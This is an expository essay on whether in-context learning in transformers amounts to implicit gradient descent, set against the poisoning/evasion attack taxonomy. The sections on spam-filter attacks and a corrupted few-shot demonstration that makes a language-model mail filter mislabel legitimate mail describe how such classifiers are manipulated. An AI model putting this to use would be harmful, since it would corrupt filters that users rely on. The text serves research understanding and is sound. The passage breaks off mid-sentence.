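# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and whether prompt examples count as training data

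## In-context learning and the line between training-time and test-time attacks

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts how it continues. When the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, a large model will often get the new case right. This ability is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds.

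Some researchers argue that a model learns from the examples in its prompt by running something like gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, on them. This claim bears on a distinction security researchers have drawn since 2006, between attacks that corrupt the data a system learns from and attacks that feed the system inputs designed to cause errors, without changing what it has learned. A malicious example in a prompt has features of both.

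### The few-shot prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested in-context learning at scale on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Most of their tests used what they call a few-shot prompt. Here is a made-up one for sorting email:

```
Label each message as spam or legitimate.

Message: Cheap watches, today only!
Label: spam

Message: Minutes of Tuesday's budget meeting attached.
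Label: legitimate

Message: You have won a prize. Click to claim.
Label: spam

Message: Can we move lunch to one o'clock?
Label:
```

The first line is an instruction. The three pairs after it are demonstrations, each an input with its answer. The last message, with its label left blank, is the query. The model only continues the text after the final "Label:", and a capable model will write "legitimate". A prompt with one demonstration is called one-shot, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot.

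Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted into the text GPT-3 could take in at once. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, does change the weights, because it trains the model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, the last of which was as good as any fine-tuned model then achieved without looking things up. Even with demonstrations, GPT-3 did badly on some reading-comprehension and inference tests, but the gain from demonstrations generally grew with the size of the model.

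Developers still write prompts with examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends them as "one of the most reliable ways to steer" the output of its Claude models. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* warns that with too many examples, a model may start to "overfit" its response to them. The term comes from training, where a model overfits if it matches the training examples so closely that it performs worse on new cases.

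### Weights and gradient descent

In-context learning is odd compared with how a model ordinarily learns, which a spam filter can illustrate on a small scale. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek describe two common kinds of filter as just a list of weights and a threshold. Each word has a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes the threshold. A language model has billions of weights and combines them in a far more complicated way, but its weights are also just numbers, and different weights give different answers to the same input.

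Training is the process of finding good values for them. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson from the company's machine-learning course, breaks gradient descent into four steps:

1. Calculate the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions on the training data are with the current weights.
2. Work out which direction to move the weights in to make the loss smaller.
3. Move them a small amount in that direction.
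4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the loss no longer falls.

In symbols, each round replaces a weight $w$ with

$$w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss, the fraction is the slope of the loss as $w$ changes, and $\eta$ (the learning rate) sets the size of the step.

A model with one weight illustrates this. It predicts $y$ as $wx$ and has two training examples ($x=1$ with $y=2$, and $x=2$ with $y=4$). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so its slope is $5w-10$. Starting from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps take $w$ to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while the loss drops from 10 to 2.5, 0.625 and about 0.16. The weight is approaching 2, which fits both examples exactly. After training, the examples can be discarded because the weight alone holds what the model learned from them. With $w=2$, the model predicts 6 for $x=3$.

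Now suppose somebody changes the second answer from 4 to −4 before training starts, without directly changing the weight or the later input. The slope becomes $5w+6$, gradient descent settles at $w=-1.2$, and the prediction for $x=3$ is −3.6.

GPT-3's weights came from the same kind of process, run over a very large body of text, and stayed fixed while Brown and colleagues tested the model. They describe an outer loop, which is training, and an inner loop, which is in-context learning and takes place within a single pass of the prompt through the model. *When Context Sticks* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the inner loop adapts the model's internal representations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) but not its weights.

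### Causative and exploratory attacks

The security framework is older than any of this. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, wrote about systems that learn to detect network intrusions and spam. They sorted attacks on such systems along three axes:

- Influence, which is about what the attacker is able to affect. An attack is either causative or exploratory.
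- Specificity, which runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one message or a small set, to indiscriminate ones, where any error of a broad kind will do.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets bad items classified as good, as when spam reaches the inbox. An availability attack causes so many errors, typically by blocking legitimate mail, that the system becomes useless.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) later added privacy as a third type of violation, for attacks that extract confidential information from the learner.

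The relevant axis here is influence, and its exact wording matters. In the 2006 version, causative attacks "alter the training process through influence over the training data", while exploratory attacks "do not alter the training process" and rely on other techniques, such as probing the system to find out what it lets through. The same group, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, restated the distinction in *The security of machine learning* (2010), where causative attacks "influence learning with control over training data" and exploratory attacks "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". They add that an exploratory attacker "does not influence the learned classifier" but can send it new items and perhaps observe its decisions.

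The terms have since changed more than the idea. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) uses the same division, and causative attacks are now usually called "poisoning". The main exploratory attack is called "evasion", which means crafting an input that a trained model gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage.

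Four scenarios from the 2010 paper show how influence and violation combine for a spam filter:

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: mail becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The attacker sends harmless mail containing the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam through | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks legitimate mail |
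| Exploratory | The spammer misspells or replaces telltale words, and today's filter misses the message | The attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam run, and bounces and angry replies flood the inbox |

Any of the four can be more or less targeted. As an example of the first, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer whose pitch is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it trains on the earlier one as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the pitch through. The attack fails if the filter has not retrained before the real campaign begins.

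### The order of moves

That dependence on timing is explicit in the formal version of the framework, which treats an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. Write $X$ for the training data, $H$ for the defender's learning procedure, $f=H(X)$ for the classifier that comes out of it, and $E$ for the data on which the classifier then has to perform. In the 2010 paper the exploratory game goes like this:

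1. The defender chooses $H$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing evaluation data.
3. Training data $X$ arrive from a source outside the attacker's control, and the defender computes $f=H(X)$.
4. The attacker's procedure takes whatever the attacker knows about $X$ and $f$ and shapes $E$ accordingly.
5. The players add up the cost of $f$'s errors on $E$.

In the causative game, the attacker chooses a procedure $A_T$ as well as $A_E$, and $A_T$ shapes the training data before the defender computes $f$. The game is otherwise the same as the exploratory one, and the defender still commits to a learning procedure first. A causative attacker can therefore do everything an exploratory attacker can. Huang and colleagues write both as one game with a training move and an evaluation move, in which an exploratory attacker does not use the training move.

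The framework places few demands on $H$. Barreno and colleagues allow "any method of selecting a hypothesis", where a hypothesis is a candidate classifier. Training also doesn't have to end. The 2006 paper already discusses online learners, which keep training while in use, and notes that this may make causative attacks easier because the attacker can try to steer each change. Huang and colleagues describe a network monitor that retrained every week. An attacker could add a little junk traffic in the first week and somewhat more each week after, until the monitor treated a large volume as normal and missed the real attack.

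### The same trick on either side of the line

Experiments on spam filters show how close together the two kinds of attack can be. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by comparing how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. Before some smoothing, the score of a word is

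$$\frac{s}{s+h},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word and $h$ the fraction of legitimate messages that do. There is no gradient descent in this, only counting, and the attack on it is a standard example of a causative one.

The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. Because they look like spam, the filter trains on them as spam, which raises the score of every word in them. For example, in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones has a score of about 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to about 0.68. Nelson and colleagues found that 101 such emails, 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the filter so unreliable that most users would be better off without it. The 1% figure makes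 the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained over six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

Lowd and Meek also put ordinary words into spam, but their attack leaves the filter's weights unchanged. It relies on the low weights those words already have, which bring the message's total below the threshold. Against filters trained on about half a million messages from Hotmail users, a well-chosen list of 150 words or fewer was enough to get half of the currently blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already been padding their mail with them, and the filters had come to treat such words as mildly suspicious.

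So one padded email could serve as an exploratory attack when it arrives and, if it later goes into the training set, have a causative effect as well. The type of attack depends on whether the filter learns from the email before making the decision the attacker cares about, which can't be determined from the email alone. For the same reason, a defence against one type of attack can help the other. Lowd and Meek had encouraging early results from retraining the filter often, but the dictionary attack depends on retraining. Moving to language models has not removed either weakness. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, as spam filters and found them vulnerable to both reworded spam and poisoned training data.

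### A demonstration that arrives after training

A mail service could run the prompt from the start on a large language model, filling the demonstration slots with messages that users have recently reported. If an attacker gets the minutes of a budget meeting into one slot with the label "spam", the model may start labelling other people's meeting notes as spam. For the user, this is much like what happened to SpamBayes. But training ended months ago and the attack doesn't change the model's weights. Once the service removes the bad demonstration, the next prompt runs on the same model it would have run on without the attack.

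Writers differ, at least in their choice of words, on whether the model learned anything from that demonstration. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that models in use do not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense, because their parameters, or weights, are frozen. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that "learning can occur during inference", which is the ordinary running of a trained model. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) also hold that models learn new patterns from prompts without any weight update, and add that how they do so is still largely unknown. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its demonstrations or recognised tasks it had seen in training. Security terms have started to blur too. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) classifies attacks through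 corrupted demonstrations as "test-time poisoning", a phrase that would have made little sense in the 2006 scheme.

In the notation of the game, the type of attack depends on what $f$ refers to. If $f$ is the language model with its fixed weights, a function that takes a whole prompt and returns a label, then $f$ was finished before the attacker did anything. The bad demonstration is part of the input $E$, and the attack is exploratory. But $f$ could also be the rule that the model applies to queries once it has been given these particular demonstrations. The demonstrations are then the training data $X$, the frozen model is the learning procedure $H$, and the attack is causative because the attacker acted before $f$ existed. This ambiguity did not arise with SpamBayes, because the only way to change the filter's rule was through its training data. The second reading assumes that in-context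 learning is literally learning, and how far that is justified seems to depend on what the model computes when it processes the demonstrations.

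## How a transformer can perform gradient descent on its prompt

The strongest evidence that a model can literally learn from its demonstrations comes from small versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers train them on regression, which means predicting a number from other numbers, instead of on text. Each prompt contains some inputs with their answers, all following one hidden rule, and then a new input. The rule is different in every prompt, so the network has to work it out from the demonstrations.

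In this setting, the claim about gradient descent is precise enough to check. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that make one simplified transformer layer give the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. When they trained such layers from random starting weights, the layers reached nearly the same solution.

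### What an attention layer computes

A transformer turns its prompt into a row of tokens, each a list of numbers. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. In most of the regression experiments, a token holds a whole demonstration, with the input $x$ and the answer $y$ side by side. The query's token holds the new input and a zero where the answer would go.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. To update one token, an attention layer does four things:

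1. It multiplies the token by a matrix $W_Q$. The result is the token's "query vector", an unlucky name here, because every token has one and not just the query at the end of the prompt.
2. It multiplies each demonstration's token by two more matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key and a value.
3. It multiplies the query vector with each key to get a score for that demonstration.
4. It multiplies each value by its score, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by a projection matrix $P$, and adds the outcome to the token.

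The four matrices are part of the model's weights. A standard transformer also applies a softmax to the scores after the third step, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, and most of the proofs are about this simpler version. If $e_j$ is the token being updated and the $e_i$ are the demonstrations, the whole calculation is

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j).$$

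### One gradient step as one layer

Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ as $Wx$ and has $N$ demonstrations to learn from. von Oswald and colleagues use the squared loss

$$L(W) = \frac{(Wx_1-y_1)^2+\dots+(Wx_N-y_N)^2}{2N},$$

which differs from the loss in the earlier one-weight example only in that it divides by $N$. Starting from $W_0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight by

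$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

The model's prediction for a new input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i^\top x).$$

Each term in this sum is a product of two things: how far off the model was on demonstration $i$, and how well that demonstration's input lines up with the new one. A linear attention update has the same form, a sum of values times scores. To make the two equal, the keys and query vectors need to contain the inputs, the values need to contain the errors, and the projection has to supply the factor $\eta/N$. These matrices do that:

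$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input and set the answer to zero. $W_V$ turns the token $(x_i, y_i)$ into $(0,\ W_0x_i-y_i)$, whose answer slot contains the model's error on that demonstration. With these signs, the answer slot of the query's token ends up containing the negative of the prediction, so the network multiplies it by −1 at the end.

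For the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope of the loss at a starting weight of 0 is half of $(0-2)\times1+(0-4)\times2$, or −5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the step moves the weight to $0.4\times5=2$, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6.

For the attention layer, the projection is $0.4/2=0.2$ and the query's token starts out as (3, 0). The layer calculates:

| Demonstration | Key | Score (key × 3) | Value | Score × value |
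|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The last column adds up to −30. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −6, so the query's token becomes (3, −6), and flipping the sign gives 6.

The layer never stores a weight of 2. Its matrices contain only 0, 1, −1 and 0.2, and the prompt does not change them. The change from 0 to 2 is an implicit update, meaning a weight change that would have the same effect as the prompt but that the network never makes. Corrupting a demonstration still has the effect it would have in training. If the second answer is −4 instead of 4, the products are −6 and 24, and the layer predicts −3.6, as the model in the earlier example did after training on the corrupted pair.

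Each additional layer can take another gradient descent step, because a layer updates the demonstrations' tokens as well as the query's. It replaces each answer with the part the model has not yet accounted for. At a learning rate of 0.4, nothing is left after the first layer. At 0.2, the first layer predicts 3 and leaves the demonstrations as (1, 1) and (2, 2). Applying a second layer with the same matrices to these remainders raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. The implied weights are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the same as those from gradient descent in the earlier example.

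With a softmax, the layer would no longer match gradient descent. The softmax would turn the scores of 3 and 6 into attention weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer would average the two answers to about 3.9, before any rescaling, instead of extrapolating to 6.

### Trained layers compared with the construction

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training could produce different ones. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten demonstrations, each with ten input numbers and one answer. For every prompt, they drew a new rule with ten random coefficients and used it to calculate the answers without noise. Each training step used about 2,000 new prompts. They compared the trained layer with the constructed one, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 prompts, and repeated the experiment with five random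 seeds.

On 10,000 new prompts, the two layers had the same average loss and made almost the same predictions. The researchers also measured how each layer's prediction changed with each of the ten query inputs, which gave them the linear model that the layer was implicitly using. The two linear models matched almost perfectly, both in distance and in cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

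Ten noiseless demonstrations are normally enough to determine ten weights exactly, so a perfect method would reduce the loss to zero. The trained layer's loss stayed at about 0.2, which is as low as one well-tuned gradient step can bring it.

Two different calculations can give similar predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After they corrected for one scaling factor, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. When they tested inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is better evidence than agreement on ordinary prompts, where any good method would do well. They also applied the trained layer up to 50 times in a row, as if each pass were another gradient step. Both methods quickly diverged with full-size updates,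 but when the researchers scaled the updates down to three quarters, the loss fell at the same rate for both.

The trained layer matched gradient descent only when its training tasks were varied. A layer trained repeatedly on a very small fixed set of tasks did not learn to perform gradient descent, but with more than about 2,000 tasks the agreement was again almost perfect.

It also gets weaker as the network becomes more like a real transformer. A single attention head (one set of the four matrices) with softmax could not match a gradient step, though two heads came much closer. For small scores, the softmax's exponential is roughly 1 plus the score, and a second head can subtract the unwanted 1. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that training reliably splits softmax heads into a positive and a negative group, which together approximate a gradient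 step with a correction for bias. The softmax layers also handled prompts longer than those they were trained on, which linear attention struggles with. So the softmax is less of an obstacle than it first seemed, at least in one-layer models.

Packing each input and its answer into one token is another simplification, since text doesn't come that way. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network appeared to use its first layer to copy each answer next to its input and its second layer to take one gradient step. This network took about ten times as long to train, and training only worked with a softmax in the first layer.

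The hidden rule can also be nonlinear. Transformers contain small networks called multilayer perceptrons, which transform each token separately. If one comes before the attention layer, the gradient step fits a linear model to the transformed inputs, which is enough to fit curves. On sine waves, the trained network again closely resembled one that explicitly took a gradient step.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, independently developed the same idea, but their construction is more complicated and needs several layers for one gradient step. They also gave a construction for ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting weights while penalising large ones. The method that a trained transformer most resembled depended on its depth. With one layer, the nearest match was a single gradient step, although the match was not close.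 With two to four layers it was ridge regression, and with eight or more it was ordinary least squares, the exact best fit. The researchers could also recover the fitted model's weights from the numbers inside the later layers. A deep enough network therefore seems to represent the implied linear model internally while processing the prompt, so that model may be more than a way of describing the output.

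### Why training finds a gradient step

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explained mathematically why training a single layer leads to gradient descent. They assumed that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that the weights of each hidden rule are independent and standard normal. They proved that a single linear attention layer can achieve its lowest possible average loss by taking one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

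Preconditioning means using different learning rates for different directions. If the inputs vary independently with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and there are $n$ demonstrations, the best learning rate for input $i$ is

$$\eta_i=\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With many demonstrations, this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, so inputs that vary a lot get small steps. A plain gradient step gives such inputs too much influence. With few demonstrations, the second term matters more and makes every step smaller, which guards against overfitting to a small sample.

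If every variance is 1, the formula simplifies to $n/(n+d+1)$. With two demonstrations of one input each, the rate is 0.5. A layer with that rate would move the weight in the example to 2.5 and predict 7.5 for an input of 3, instead of the correct 6. The rate of 0.4 gave the correct answer because it suited the inputs 1 and 2, but a trained layer has to use the rate that is best on average over its training prompts.

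Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training reaches this optimum from a suitable random start, at least in an idealised version with infinitely small steps. They also found that the layer makes large errors when the inputs in a prompt have a different distribution from those it trained on, because its weights contain learning rates for the training inputs. Training on a variety of distributions did not fix this for linear attention, but larger transformers with a softmax were less affected.

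The proofs also make the single-layer result less surprising. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, showed that the best single layer still takes one gradient step towards a linear fit when the training prompts follow nonlinear rules, such as the output of a random neural network. They think this is because the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complicated structure in the answers. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that a network made only of linear attention, whatever its weights and number of layers, maintains a linear model of the demonstrations at every layer. Since the architecture already guarantees a linear model, the informative finding is which update the network learns.

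The theory is less complete for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues identified the best two-layer network only under restrictions on its weights. For more layers, they showed that preconditioned gradient descent corresponds to a point where the training loss is essentially flat. This need not be the lowest point, though their experiments suggest that it is. In five runs with three-layer networks, the training loss fell almost to zero, and the learned matrices approached the predicted ones but got no closer to those of plain gradient descent.

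### Deeper networks and second-order methods

Plain gradient descent also failed to describe the deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained, because the networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. A variant the researchers named GD++ matched well. It transforms the inputs at each step so that the loss has more even curvature in different directions. For a five-layer network, they had to fit a learning rate and a transformation strength for each layer. The network's predictions then agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++, but the test of averaging the weights no longer worked.

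Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that gradient descent is the wrong description of such networks. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, and can reach the answer in far fewer steps.

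They compared transformers with a second-order method called Iterative Newton. In the running example, the exact weight is the sum of the $x_iy_i$ divided by the sum of the $x_i^2$, or 10/5. Iterative Newton avoids the division by starting with a guess $m$ for 1/5 and repeatedly replacing it with $2m-5m^2$. The weight is then $10m$. Starting from $m=0.1$, it compares with gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2 as follows:

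| Estimate of the weight | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
| Iterative Newton | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 | 1.99997 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining error, while each Newton step squares it, measured as a fraction of the correct answer, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles. Gradient descent on a single weight could match this speed with a better learning rate, as it did with 0.4, but when there are many weights, one rate usually can't work well in every direction.

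Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with softmax attention and the GPT-2 architecture on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 demonstrations. They read out a prediction after every layer and checked which Newton step and which gradient descent step it resembled most. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps. The number of gradient steps needed to match this progress grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

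In a harder test, the loss curved 100 times more sharply in some directions than in others. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still performed like 21 steps of Newton's method. The steep directions differed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed set of learning rates would work for all prompts. This also rules out the kind of preconditioning that Ahn and colleagues found in single layers.

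This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in deep networks, but not proof that they run Newton's method. Another method that estimates curvature matched about as well, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. They also constructed a transformer that performs Newton's method exactly, using one layer per step plus eight layers for setup and readout. A 12-layer network built this way could perform only four steps, so the trained networks, which did as well as 21 steps, must work differently.

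Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. A single linear attention layer can perform only about one gradient step, so the two kinds of method differ only in deeper networks. Vladymyrov and colleagues, who include von Oswald, later proved that GD++ is a second-order method and can converge about as fast as Newton's method. The inputs it transforms carry curvature information from one layer to the next. Fu and colleagues cite this proof in support of their view. Both groups think that the network fits a linear model to the demonstrations and improves it from layer to layer. For deep networks, "gradient descent" is at best a loose name for this process.

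The method a network learns also depends on its training. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different amounts of noise in the answers. The transformers learned to adjust their predictions to the noise and did better than GD++. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports on transformers that write out a series of estimates before answering. They learned gradient descent when trained only to imitate it. After further training on the correct weights, they switched to a faster method that carries over momentum from earlier steps.

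Researchers keep finding more methods that attention can perform in principle. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives weights that calculate the least-squares answer directly, without gradient steps. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that, when the answers are categories instead of numbers, as in spam filtering, a standard softmax transformer can take one exact gradient step per layer, with the length of each step normalised. Neither construction shows that a network would learn these weights without being steered towards them.

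### How far the regression results reach

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the network on the same task they tested it on. They gave it a huge number of regression prompts, and it could lower its loss only by getting better at fitting the demonstrations. GPT-3 instead learned to continue text from books and web pages, and worked examples were only a small part of what it had to predict.

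The networks are also small. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, point out that this kind of research requires training a model from scratch, and that most of it uses transformers with fewer than six layers. They warn that the conclusions may not carry over to larger models. The 12-layer networks of Fu and colleagues are deeper, but they too were trained only on regression problems.

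von Oswald and colleagues made similar reservations from the start. They expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" and said that gradient descent might be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning. They nevertheless suggested that language models learn in context through something similar. Their experiments make that plausible, since attention can do the calculation and ordinary training can find the weights for it. But a language model can also lower its loss by copying patterns or recognising familiar tasks, and researchers who have looked for gradient descent in pretrained models disagree about whether it is there.

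## How any prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

Unlike the regression results, a theorem by Dherin and colleagues applies to ordinary transformers and any prompt, including one with no demonstrations. For every prompt and query, some change to the model's weights gives the same output for the query alone. The proof is only a few lines of algebra, and the theorem shows less about learning than it may seem to.

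### The rank-one identity

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. Within a block, the rest of the prompt can affect the query's token only through attention. Write $A(x)$ for the attention layer's output when it receives the query $x$ alone, and $A(C,x)$ for its output when a context $C$ comes first. The effect of the context is the difference

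$$\delta = A(C,x)-A(x).$$

The perceptron begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. With the context, this gives $WA(C,x)$, which equals $WA(x)+W\delta$. To get the same result without the context, $W$ has to change by some $\Delta W$ that turns $A(x)$ into the missing part, $W\delta$. This one does:

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ puts $A(x)^\top A(x)$ in the numerator, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W\delta$. The rest of the perceptron then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. This requires only that $A(x)$ is not zero. $\Delta W$ is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change to a matrix.

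Suppose that $W$ is the single row (1, 2), and that the attention output is (1, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. The perceptron's first step gives $1\times3+2\times1=5$ with the context and 3 without it. Since $\delta$ is (2, 0), $W\delta$ is 2, and $\|A(x)\|^2$ is 2, the formula gives a weight change of (1, 1). The new weights are (2, 3), and multiplying them by the attention output without the context, (1, 1), gives 5.

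Any other pair of numbers that adds up to 2 would also have worked. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest change, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

### Why each query needs its own change

The formula contains $A(x)$, so the change depends on the query as well as on the context. Here are two more queries with the same context and the same $W$:

| Query | Output without context | Output with context | Result to match | Smallest change |
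|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 0) |
| Third | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) |

Applying the first query's change to the second query gives 2 instead of 3. The change (2, 0) works for both, because two adjustable numbers can satisfy two conditions. But no single change works for all three queries. The second requires the first number to be 2 and the third requires the second number to be 1, so they add up to 3, but the first query requires a total of 2. Real weight matrices have thousands of columns instead of two, but a model may receive any number of queries.

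This differs from the regression construction, where the demonstrations moved the implied weight from 0 to 2 whatever the query was. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain why linear attention allows a change that is the same for every query. The demonstrations add a fixed matrix, the sum of the products of their keys and values, and the layer multiplies every query vector by it. Chen and colleagues could therefore store a context exactly for all later inputs, but only by adding a new term to the attention layer, because the existing attention weights cannot in general hold it. With ordinary softmax attention, the demonstrations' effect does not reduce to a fixed matrix multiplied by the query, and the same conversion was only approximate for GPT-2.

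Dherin and colleagues present their result as a counterpoint because it shows that changing the perceptron's existing weights can reproduce the effect of a context exactly. This holds for only one query at a time.

### The experiments

To check the formulas in a deep network, Dherin and colleagues trained a ten-block transformer on regression prompts. They ran it normally, then ran it on the query alone with changed weights in every block. Over 100 test problems, the block outputs from the two runs agreed to within about $10^{-6}$. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that the formulas and code are right.

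Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. They gave demonstrations one at a time to a one-block model that could already do regression in context, and calculated the implicit update for a test query after each one. They also trained the same perceptron weights on the same examples with ordinary gradient descent. The error on the test query fell similarly in both cases, and the two changes of weights pointed in similar directions.

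The researchers conclude that the implicit updates are "task-relevant learning rather than mere algebraic coincidences". The falling error is weak evidence for this, because an implicit update reproduces the model's in-context prediction by definition, and they had trained the model to make good predictions. The similar directions are stronger evidence because they do not follow from the identity. However, the model had one block and worked on problems with two input numbers, which is close to the setting where others had already found gradient steps.

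### Where the gradient descent comes from

Dherin and colleagues also describe the implicit update as a form of gradient descent. If the context grows by one token at a time, the formula gives a sequence of weights $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$. Each step satisfies

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W),$$

with a learning rate $h$ of $1/\|A(x)\|^2$. The trace multiplies the matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds up the results. Its slope is therefore just $\Delta_i$, which Dherin and colleagues define as the step itself, divided by $-h$.

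Any sequence of weights can be written as a series of gradient steps if the loss can change at each step. For example, if a single weight moves arbitrarily from 0 to 5 and then to 3, then with a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-5w$ and the second is one on the loss $2w$. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows algebraically from any additive sequence of updates.

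Here the attention layer determines the step and the loss is derived from it afterwards, whereas in ordinary training the loss determines the step. This loss has no minimum unless the step is zero, and it does not measure whether any answer is right. For linear attention on regression prompts, the implicit update does reduce to a gradient step on the squared error, but this result requires the assumptions that the general theorem was meant to remove.

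Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, found a gradient step in softmax attention by a different method. The exponential of a score is equal to a product $\phi(k)^\top\phi(q)$, where $k$ is the key, $q$ is the query vector and $\phi$ turns each of them into a much longer vector. They define a separate "dual model" that predicts $W\phi(q)$ and give it one gradient step on the loss

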